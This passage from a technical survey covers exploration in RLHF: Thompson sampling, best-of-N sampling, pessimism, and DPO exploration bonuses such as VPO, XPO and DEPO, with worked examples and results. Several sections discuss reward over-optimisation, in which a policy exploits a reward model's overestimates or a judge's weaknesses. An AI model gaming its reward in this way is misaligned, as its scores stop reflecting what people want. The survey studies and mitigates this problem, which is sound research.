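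Training one policy on the average of the draws takes much less compute, but it removes the exploration. Suppose response A has a known reward of 1 and response B has a reward of either 2 or −2, with equal probability. The reference policy writes both equally often, and β is 0.1. A Thompson agent acts as if B is worth 2 half the time, so it writes B in about half of its responses. A policy trained on the average reward treats B as worth 0 and writes it once in 22,000 responses.

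The most common substitute, best-of-N sampling, keeps one policy and samples N responses from it. The agent scores them under a posterior draw and takes the highest. It can then score the same candidates under a new draw with almost no extra computation. Dwaracherla and colleagues used N = 100 both to choose questions and to produce the evaluated answers, so they never trained a policy. They point out that N has a similar effect to the penalty coefficient, since a small N keeps the answers close to the original model's and a larger N makes them follow the reward more closely.

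Best-of-N sampling can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the original policy. With N = 100, an answer that the policy writes once in a million samples appears at most once in 10,000, while the ideal policy for β = 0.1 might use it in 2% of its answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version that chooses among n candidates at random, favouring high rewards, and proves that the gap between its expected reward and the ideal policy's shrinks at a rate of 1/n. Even so, a large sample will usually miss a rare answer, since 10,000 candidates contain the one-in-a-million answer only 1% of the time.

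A fixed policy also limits what the agent can eventually achieve. When Liu and colleagues tested Dwaracherla and colleagues' approach, the agent stopped improving once its reward model converged. Their own agent takes its candidates from a policy that is still being trained. To keep that policy from averaging out the uncertainty, they train it partly on comparisons labelled by randomly chosen members of the reward ensemble. This extra training improved performance in their tests with a one-billion-parameter model and simulated preferences.

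*Sample, Don't Search*, a 2025 paper, describes another way to avoid training. The method generates a chain of responses whose distribution gradually approaches that of the ideal policy for a given reward. An agent could in principle run such a chain for each posterior draw, but it would have to generate many responses to get one it could use.

An ensemble of policies can stand in for the posterior over reward functions. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) does this by inverting the formula for the ideal policy. Any policy π is ideal for the reward β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant, so different policies imply different reward functions. The sixteen policies in the ensemble share nearly all their parameters and differ only in small matrices added to the last layer. Each policy trains on the same responses but gives them its own random weights, and the agent picks a policy at random to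 write each response. Training the ensemble took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than training a single policy.

The ensemble represents uncertainty less precisely, since sixteen members can't express a 1% chance that a response is the best. The members also start out identical and lack the fixed random networks that make the members of reward ensembles disagree where there are no data, so they may agree too much about untried responses. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that sharing weights may weaken the approximation and that their regret bound covers exact Thompson sampling, not their ensemble. In their molecular design tests, though, the ensemble's disagreement closely tracked its errors. All their rewards were computed, so the method remains untested on human comparisons.

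*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, a 2025 paper, trains a single model to generate each response with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. This avoids a separate training run for each posterior draw, but it requires a reward model with a usable posterior.

### When a single reward estimate is enough

Most pipelines give the policy only one score per response. For a final decision, this loses nothing as long as the score is the true posterior mean. The policy's objective is linear in the reward, and the penalty doesn't depend on the reward at all. Averaging the whole objective over the posterior therefore gives the same result as averaging the reward first:

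$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\bar r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r̄ is the posterior mean. If nobody will ever give feedback again, B in the example is worth 0 on average and A is worth 1, so the policy should write A. It makes no difference whether B's reward is certainly 0 or might be 2 or −2.

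An agent that averages over an ensemble of reward models has to average the quantity its training objective uses. Suppose B's reward is higher than A's by 6 with probability 25%, and lower by 1 with probability 75%. B's expected advantage is 0.75, but under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would choose B only 45% of the time. Training therefore favours B if the objective is expected reward and A if it is expected win rate. Asghari and colleagues train their policy on choice probabilities, so the corresponding average would be the mean choice probability across the ensemble. They use the choice probability from the point estimate instead.

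The argument also fails if learning continues, because the policy then determines which responses people compare next. Finding out whether B's reward is 2 or −2 would raise the expected reward of each later response from 1 to 1.5, a gain of 500 over a thousand responses to such prompts. A policy that writes B once in 22,000 responses will probably never get this gain.

Asghari and colleagues' method has a milder form of this problem. They use an ensemble to pick response pairs, but nothing encourages the policy to generate responses whose reward is uncertain. They list uncertainty about the language model itself as future work.

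### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

A trained reward model's score is usually the best fit to the data, which isn't the same as a posterior mean. The difference matters most for the responses that score highest. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the error when someone picks the best of N items by a noisy score. If V is the variance of the errors and λ is the share of the scores' variance that reflects true quality, the winner's score is too high on average by

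$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; m_N$$

where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Suppose that true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so λ is 0.5. The best-scoring of sixteen responses then has an average score of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. Half of the apparent gain is false, though the choice is still better than a random one.

Choosing the response with the highest score can lead an agent to a worse response when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the agent has one familiar response, which it correctly scores at 1, and several unfamiliar ones that are all worth 0. If the errors in the unfamiliar scores have a standard deviation of 1, the agent will choose a response worth 0 whenever at least one of those errors exceeds 1.

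| Unfamiliar responses | Average score of the choice | Average true reward of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.00 |

Training a policy hard against a reward model is a very wide search for outputs that the reward model scores highly. As the search widens, the reward model's score rises while the true reward falls to zero.

A true posterior mean would prevent this because it accounts for how unreliable each score is. In the sixteen-response example, it would halve every score, and the winner's average would be 1.25, its true value. In the table, it would reduce every unfamiliar score to 0, and the agent would stay with the familiar response. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to online experiments, where companies use the same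 data to choose a product change and estimate its benefit. The correction depends on a sensible prior, which a neural reward model lacks for unfamiliar text.

Averaging an ensemble's scores reduces only the errors that its members don't share, and heads on one backbone probably share many. If the errors of k scores have correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of a single score, a formula that Arbuzov uses for panels of judges. With 100 heads and a correlation of 0.5, about half the variance remains, and adding more heads will barely reduce it.

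In RLHF, the result is called over-optimisation, where the policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers levels off or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known evidence, from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and found that optimising a policy against a weaker one eventually lowered the score it received from the stronger one.

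Recent experiments show the same problem with other kinds of reward. Menet and colleagues trained a model on programming problems, with rewards based on fewer than three tests per problem on average, and evaluated it on about 37 others. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm overfitted the training tests when they added a fast-learning output layer. Their policy ensemble had a similar design, but its gains carried over to the other tests.

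*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. Over-optimisation comes from comparisons that are missing from the data, so the policy can't learn from what it has that an unfamiliar answer is bad. Fresh feedback helps because the policy now writes the overestimated answers most often, so people see and reject them, and their scores fall.

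### Uncertainty that describes the old policy

Even good uncertainty estimates can become outdated as the policy changes. In the earlier linear example, 99 trials of the action with features (1, 0) reduced the standard deviation of its reward to 0.10. If the policy moves to an action with features (0.6, 0.8), the standard deviation is 0.80. A developer who measured uncertainty only on the old policy's outputs would underestimate it by a factor of eight.

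Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the posterior is wrong. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can happen even with unlimited data. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation on the training responses, which may be a poor approximation on other responses.

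Suppose people like detail up to a point, so that the true reward is 4d − d², where d is the amount of detail. The old policy's responses all have d close to 1, and the reward model can represent only straight lines. It learns a slope of about 2, which is correct near d = 1.

| Amount of detail | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 |

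More comparisons from the old policy narrow the posterior over the slope, so the agent becomes more certain of the 9. An exploration rule based on uncertainty then won't select very detailed answers for feedback, and the policy will write more and more of them. Neural networks are far more flexible than straight lines, so the mismatch is usually less extreme.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by reweighting the old comparisons. If the new policy makes one response in a pair ten times as likely and the other five times as likely, the comparison gets fifty times the weight. This needs no new labels, and it improved the final policy in their tests on summaries and chatbot answers. But a few comparisons can get most of the weight, and the paper's error bound grows with the largest weight, so Ackermann and colleagues also consider ways to flatten the weights. Reweighting can't provide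 evidence about answers that never appeared in the data.

Another option is to collect new data on the current policy's outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the policy proposes experiments and a second model predicts how much each will help. Training increasingly favours proposals with high predicted gains that the second model's records don't cover. The system therefore periodically runs some of the current policy's top-rated proposals, because overestimates collect among them, and adds the real results to the records. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, and finds that the policy learns faster.

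The most direct remedy is to retrain often on fresh comparisons, but this takes a lot of compute. Asghari and colleagues' periodic version retrains both models from their starting points after every 25,600 choices, which makes about eight rounds for 200,000 choices. Halving the interval would double the number of rounds. Online RLHF avoids this repeated retraining.

Reward models don't always lose accuracy quickly as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrates an AI judge on answers from four language models, freezes it, and uses it to train a fifth. Across the 25,600 samples in each run, the judge's probabilities stayed close to the policy's true accuracy, and its average reward never rose above that accuracy. This is encouraging, but the questions had an answer key, and judgments of correctness may carry over to a new policy better than judgments of style. The policy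 also had only 1.7 billion parameters, so it may have been too small to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Optimism for gathering data, pessimism for release

Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and response B has an estimated reward of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. An optimistic agent adds two standard deviations and gets 1.2 for A and 2.4 for B, so the uncertainty about B strengthens the case for trying it. A pessimistic agent subtracts two standard deviations and gets 0.8 for A and 0 for B, so it avoids B because of the same uncertainty.

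While collecting data, an optimistic agent can correct its own mistakes. If B is bad, a few comparisons will show it, though labelling them takes some time. A pessimistic agent that avoids B gets no evidence about it and stays uncertain, so its mistakes go uncorrected. An optimistic agent can still waste questions on uncertainty that doesn't matter. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the main difficulty as finding the pairs whose uncertainty is most relevant to improving the policy.

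After release, the policy may get no more feedback, and users bear the consequences of its answers. B would still be the better choice on mean reward, at 1.2 against 1.0, but only if 1.2 is a true posterior mean. If B scored highest among thousands of candidates, its estimate is probably too high, and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is a rough correction. This pessimism can also provide a guarantee that holds whatever the true reward is, without relying on a correct prior. However, it makes the policy give up B even when B is better.

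Huang and colleagues make this precise with a coverage coefficient:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and 1,000 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives once in a thousand samples. The amount of data a pessimistic method needs to match any given policy depends on that policy's own coefficient. Methods without pessimism generally need enough data for the worst-covered policy they might choose.

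Huang and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty discourages unfamiliar answers too weakly. Suppose the reward model overestimates some answer by 5, and the policy raises that answer's share from 0.001% to 1%. The expected score rises by 0.05. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty rises by only 0.006, so the change still improves the policy's objective. Huang and colleagues instead penalise the coverage coefficient, which would add a penalty of about 1.0 here and outweigh the gain. This stronger penalty would also block the change if the answer really were better by 5. Their practical algorithm combines both penalties and needs only a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

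The pessimism can also go into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this and then trains the policy with no KL penalty. This method matched or beat several existing ones, but the tests used fairly small models and fixed datasets.

An agent can follow both principles by using one policy to collect data and another for release. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects its comparisons actively and then computes a final policy that maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data. Asghari and colleagues take a simpler approach, collecting data with top-5 sampling, which makes the responses varied, but evaluating the policy by always taking the most likely token.

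The best way to collect data also depends on who reads the responses. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, choosing both responses by Thompson sampling gave the best responses during collection. But the final policy was better when the agent chose only the first response that way and picked the second to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. Even choosing pairs by uncertainty alone led to a better final policy than two Thompson draws. Choosing the second response for uncertainty therefore suits paid labelling, where only the final policy matters. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) argues that when the feedback comes from users, both responses have to be good, which rules out using one purely for exploration.

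Separate policies also bring back the coverage problem. If the collecting policy writes mostly strange responses, the data may contain little about the ordinary ones that the released policy will write. One solution is to include a response from the release candidate in every comparison. Verma and colleagues' rule similarly compares the response that has the highest estimated reward with an optimistic challenger. The collecting policy still has to learn to write responses that look promising but uncertain. The obvious approach is to add a bonus to its training objective, but Li and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can completely cancel a common form of bonus.

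## Building optimism into the policy's training objective

An exploration bonus is an extra term in the policy's training loss. It pushes the policy toward responses that might turn out to be good, and it doesn't require an ensemble or other posterior over rewards. Most of these bonuses are added to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

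### From reward to policy and back

Under the KL penalty, the ideal policy for a reward r, written with the normalising constant Z(x) that makes its probabilities sum to 1, is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

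$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels, which leaves

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

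DPO adjusts the policy until this formula fits people's choices as well as possible. It uses the same loss as fitting a reward model, but replaces the score with β log(π/π_ref), the policy's implicit reward. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is much simpler to implement than the two-stage pipeline and trains more stably.

Suppose the reference policy writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, β is 0.5, A's reward is 0 and B's is 1. Then Z is 0.9 + 0.1e² = 1.64, and the best policy writes A 55% of the time and B 45%. Its implicit rewards are −0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Both are too low by β log Z, which is 0.25, so the difference between them is correct.

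DPO can also run online, but it then explores only passively. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with two responses in which the reference policy rarely writes the better one. With β = 0.01, online DPO can go through 134,000 comparisons without ever producing a policy close to the best.

### Three versions of one bonus

Many different reward functions may fit the comparisons about equally well. An optimistic agent picks one under which it could do very well. If J(r, π) is the expected reward of policy π minus its KL penalty, and ℓ(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, the agent chooses

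$$\hat r = \arg\min_r\Big[\ell(r) - \alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big]$$

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The agent then follows the best policy for r̂. As with upper confidence bounds, further comparisons correct an overestimate, but here nobody has to compute a bound. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, trace the idea to work on adaptive control by Kumar and Becker in 1982.

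The maximum in this formula has a simple value. By the expression for the reward above, r − β log(π_r/π_ref) equals β log Z for every response, so its average under any policy is also β log Z:

$$\max_\pi J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, the policy earns 0.45 on average and pays a penalty of 0.20, which leaves 0.25, the value of β log Z.

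Cen and colleagues noticed a problem with using this as a bonus. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so adding 3 to every reward raises the bonus by 3 at no cost. They fix the level by requiring the average reward to be zero under some fixed distribution of responses, π_cal. Averaging the expression for the reward over π_cal then gives

$$\beta\log Z(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

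VPO adds this bonus to the DPO loss. The bonus lowers the probability of the responses that π_cal produces, which leaves more probability for other responses.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same bonus. Its method, SELM, measures each reward relative to the average reward of the reference policy's responses, so any constant cancels. XPO, a method by Xie and colleagues, adds α log π(ỹ) to the loss for each past response ỹ from the reference policy, which is a one-line change to the code for online DPO. Xie and colleagues derive this term by a different argument, which treats each token as a separate action.

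| Method | Responses that the bonus makes less likely |
|---|---|
| XPO | Samples from the original reference policy |
| SELM | Samples from the previous round's policy, which becomes the new reference policy |
| VPO | Samples from a fixed distribution; in practice, rejected responses |

If nobody has compared A with B, the bonus alone determines what the policy does. The next table gives the bonus's value when π_cal is the reference policy.

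| B's reward minus A's | Best policy's share of B | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 0.15 |
| −1 | 1.5% | 0.05 |
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.73 |

The bonus is largest when B, the rarely written response, is much better, so a policy that maximised the bonus exactly would try B. But the bonus also rises if B becomes less likely. It is flat at the reference policy, where training starts, so small training steps could make B either more or less likely. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this term makes their objective non-convex, so training may not find the best solution.

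These bonuses gave modest gains over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, SELM scored 24.3% after three rounds of training and DPO scored 22.2%, both starting from Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 34.7% and 33.2%. After two rounds, DPO was slightly ahead with both models. VPO scored 22.5% in the Zephyr set-up. In all these runs, a small reward model chose between the responses, so the results don't show how the methods would perform if people chose.

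### Switching the sign

Reversing the sign of the bonus makes VPO pessimistic, so training favours reward functions under which even the best policy does poorly. Cen and colleagues use this version when no more feedback will be collected. They show that it is equivalent to choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward function, where a reward function is less plausible the worse it fits the data. If π_cal is the reference policy, the reversed term keeps the policy from dropping the reference policy's responses. In the table above, it would favour a difference of 0 and leave the policy unchanged.

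Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version of VPO on multiple-choice science questions, using 3,357 comparisons for training. DPO's accuracy fell as training continued, while VPO's held steady. They tested the optimistic version on writing summaries, with another language model as the judge. It beat online DPO in 45.0% of comparisons, lost in 40.7%, and tied in the rest. A stronger bonus made progress during training less steady.

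### What XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy even if the reference policy almost never writes the best responses. The number of comparisons it needs depends on a quantity called coverability:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_\mu\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Here Π is the set of policies that training could produce, and μ is any distribution over responses. Coverability is low if a single distribution gives reasonable probability to everything any of these policies might write. The agent doesn't have to know that distribution.

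Suppose there are only two possible responses and the reference policy writes the better one once in a million samples. A policy that always writes the better one is a million times as likely to produce it as the reference policy is, so a guarantee based on the reference policy's coverage would be useless. Coverability, however, is at most 2, because no policy can make either response more than twice as likely as it is under a distribution that gives each a probability of one half.

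To come within ε of the best penalised value, XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C_cov log|Π|/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the range of rewards. The theorem assumes that Π contains the best policy, that no policy in Π differs too much from the reference policy, and that training minimises the loss exactly. XPO's bound has no factor that grows exponentially as β falls, whereas Cen and colleagues' regret bound for VPO contains e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward function's weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 163,000.

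It is unclear how much the guarantee means for a language model. Coverability is small only if the policies overlap enough for one distribution to cover them all, and the theorem doesn't show that this holds for real language models. If the policies have little in common, coverability can be as large as the number of possible texts.

### When the penalty cancels the bonus

Li and colleagues object that the bonus does nothing if nobody fixes the level of the rewards. The bonus is then simply β log Z. If the policy's implicit reward takes the place of r, it becomes

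$$\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\beta\log 1=0$$

The bonus is zero for every policy, so training reduces to ordinary DPO. With a separate reward model, the bonus can be nonzero, but training can increase it by adding a constant to all rewards. In the example, adding 3 to both rewards raises the bonus from 0.25 to 3.25. The predicted choices stay the same, and the best policy still writes B 45% of the time.

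Li and colleagues also tested this version of the bonus, and its results were identical to DPO's. They prove that with several other penalties in place of the KL divergence, the bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. With one of these, the Hellinger distance, the bonus lowered the Mistral model's win rate from 72.7% to 71.5%.

The same paper explains why the published methods explore anyway. SELM's subtraction removes the constant. XPO's bonus comes from an argument that works for the KL penalty but doesn't extend to the others. VPO fixes the level with π_cal, but Li and colleagues point out that its implementation instead uses rejected responses, which don't satisfy the condition in its derivation. Their objection is therefore mainly to the theory behind these bonuses and to any implementation that follows it literally.

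They propose a family of replacements, the General Exploratory Bonus. They call a bonus optimistic if it raises a response's probability more strongly the less often earlier policies wrote that response. Their simplest version for the KL penalty is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from A to B raises this bonus by 0.008, and moving it the other way lowers it by 0.008. The corresponding bonus with log π rises by about 0.0005 in both cases. The new bonus therefore favours the rare response from the start. Both bonuses are optimistic under Li and colleagues' definition because it applies to each probability separately, without the constraint that they sum to 1.

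They compared the methods after three rounds of training, with a reward model supplying the choices. The win rates compare each trained model with the same model before training.

| Method | Mistral | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| New bonus, simplest version | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| New bonus, best of three versions | 81.0% | 75.0% |

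None of the older bonuses beat DPO on both models. SELM did worse than DPO on Mistral, and VPO and XPO did worse on Llama. The new bonuses beat DPO on both, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. The table gives no margins of error, and the best of the three versions differs between the models. The trained policies produced more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy, but a standard measure of variety in wording barely changed.

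Gains were larger on hard mathematics. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that the model Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000 that it rarely solved. After training, they measured how often at least one of sixteen attempts was correct. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the rate was 23.2% with DPO and between 28.2% and 29.5% with the new bonuses. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, it was 57.8% with DPO and between 64.6% and 65.8% with the bonuses. A program checked the answers, so the result supports using a bonus when good responses are rare but provides little evidence about learning from human feedback.

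### Lopsided comparisons teach little

A policy that writes better responses may still learn slowly if people compare them with much worse ones, because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in reward grows. Its slope is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and 0.0025 when they differ by 6. The table shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

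| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better response | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 12,000 |

For large differences, each extra unit of reward multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about e, or 2.7, which is how exponential factors enter the guarantees. A typical proof first limits the error in the predicted choice probabilities, then divides by the slope of probability against reward difference to get the error in the rewards. If rewards can differ by as much as R, the smallest slope is about e^(−R), so dividing by it multiplies the error by about e^R. XPO's bound on the remaining shortfall contains e^(2R), so the number of comparisons contains e^(4R). With R = 6, that factor is about 26 billion.

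Xie and colleagues called this exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues showed that an agent can avoid it by changing the opponent, the policy that writes the second response in each comparison. XPO keeps the reference policy as the opponent throughout.

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, works in about R stages:

1. Keep the opponent fixed and train the policy to beat it as often as possible.
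2. Make the resulting policy the new opponent.
3. Repeat.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 6, the first opponent's responses have a reward of 0, and training gets the policy's win rate within one percentage point of the best possible. The best response would win 99.75% of the time, so the policy wins 98.75%, which corresponds to a reward of 4.4. If this policy becomes the opponent, the best response beats it 84% of the time. A new policy that wins 83% has a reward of 5.93. The same error in the win rate now leaves a reward shortfall of 0.07 instead of 1.6.

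The proof covers two cases. If a response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. If its reward is more than 1 above the opponent's, the policy has made enough progress to become a better opponent. After about R stages, few responses can still be in the second case. The resulting bound on the number of comparisons grows like R⁷. Doubling the range R from 6 to 12 multiplies this bound by 128, while it multiplies XPO's bound by 26 billion. Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features, and an appendix extends it to more general models.

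SE-POPO also replaces the bonus on reward with a bonus on the estimated win rate against the opponent. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves win rates unchanged, so it can't increase this bonus. Computing the full bonus requires fresh samples from the policy during training. Chen and colleagues found this too slow, so in their experiments they kept only the part that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, which is very similar to XPO's bonus.

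A separate test supports changing the opponent. After three rounds of DPO, Chen and colleagues' model reached a win rate of 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the initial policy. The SE-POPO and XPO policies both produced responses about 4% longer than those of the DPO policy. Chen and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of earlier responses encourages longer ones.

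### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

The bonuses so far depend on how likely a response is, which is a poor measure of how much is already known about it from people's choices. For example, a rare response may closely resemble hundreds that people have judged. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) instead adds an explicit confidence bonus to each response's estimated reward, then computes the best policy for the total. This bonus differs between responses, so it doesn't cancel as a constant would.

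DEPO, the method that Zhang, Tang and colleagues propose, computes such a bonus from the language model's own features. For each response, it averages the last layer's activations over the text and compresses them to 512 numbers. If ψ is the difference between the features of two responses, the uncertainty about their difference in reward is

$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

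where the sum runs over past comparisons, and γ and λ are constants that set the scale of the uncertainty and the strength of the prior. The uncertainty is high for pairs that differ in ways that few past comparisons have tested. In the theoretical version, the policy gets a bonus for writing responses with high uncertainty.

The formula used in the experiments is different. To avoid sampling new responses during training, it adds up a term for each past comparison,

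$$\alpha\,\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b\right)$$

where y′ is the opponent's response. This term makes the opponent's responses more likely, whereas SE-POPO's bonus makes them less likely. The uncertainty b is now a fixed number for each comparison, so it affects training only by changing the slope of the logistic curve. Zhang, Tang and colleagues scale b to have a median of about 0.02, which changes the slope by at most about 2%. If their code follows this formula, the measured uncertainty can hardly account for the results.

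The results were good. All four methods in the table started from the same Llama-3-8B model for the first two tests and from a 7B-parameter coding model for the third.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Medium-difficulty coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 15.2% |
| SE-POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 18.8% |

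The reported margins on held-out prompts are small, between 0.5 and 0.7 points on the first two tests. DEPO's comparisons also covered a wider range of features than those of the other methods. A reward model supplied the choices in the first two tests, and program tests supplied them in the third.

DEPO's second regret bound is never smaller than its first, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is supposed to improve from d√T to √(dT/g) if the comparisons cover all d feature directions, where g is the least average coverage of any direction. But the paper also limits the length of ψ to 1, so the coverage of all d directions adds up to at most 1 and g can't exceed 1/d. This makes √(dT/g) at least d√T. Both bounds also keep a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

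### Are these bonuses Bayesian?

Formally, an optimistic loss can look like Bayesian inference. The DPO loss is minus the log-likelihood of the choices, so subtracting α times the best penalised value has the same effect as a prior proportional to

$$e^{\alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)}$$

The trained policy then corresponds to the most probable reward function under the posterior. But this prior doesn't describe anyone's beliefs about people's preferences. In Cen and colleagues' theorem, α grows roughly as the square root of the planned number of comparisons, and a belief about preferences shouldn't depend on how many questions the agent plans to ask. VPO also reverses the prior when data collection ends, whereas a Bayesian agent would keep the same posterior and use it to make a different decision.

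XPO, SELM, VPO and SE-POPO each produce one policy, with one implicit reward per response. That isn't enough to draw a sample for Thompson sampling, find the pair of responses on which posterior samples differ most, or calculate whether another question is worth asking. These methods use the optimism of upper confidence bounds without a posterior. DEPO comes closer, because V is, up to a constant, the inverse covariance matrix of a Bayesian linear model with normal noise. But V doesn't account for how lopsided each comparison was, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues tune its scale for performance.

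The bonuses are still useful because they change which responses the policy writes, which a posterior over rewards can't do on its own. An agent could use a bonus to generate unusual candidates and an ensemble of reward models to choose which two a person should compare.

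## How much feedback exploration has saved in language models

The largest reported savings come from two Google DeepMind experiments, published in 2024 and 2026, in which an exploring agent needed roughly a tenth as many comparisons as a passive one. The 2024 experiment kept the language model fixed, while the 2026 experiment trained it along with the reward model, so the two results measure different things. Both experiments used a large reward model to simulate human feedback.

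### A fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano, one of Google's smaller models, to write 100 candidate responses to each prompt. Their agents picked two of these for comparison and updated their reward models after every 32 choices. To measure what an agent had learned, the researchers gave it 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, the agent drew another 100 responses and submitted the one with the highest estimated reward, which was compared with a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the agent's response. This rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, and it correctly predicted about 75% of human choices in held-out data.

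Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000 queries. Infomax learned very quickly at first but later fell far behind. A third active agent used Boltzmann exploration, which picks responses at random but favours those with high estimated rewards. This was the best rule the researchers found that ignored uncertainty, but double Thompson sampling clearly beat it.

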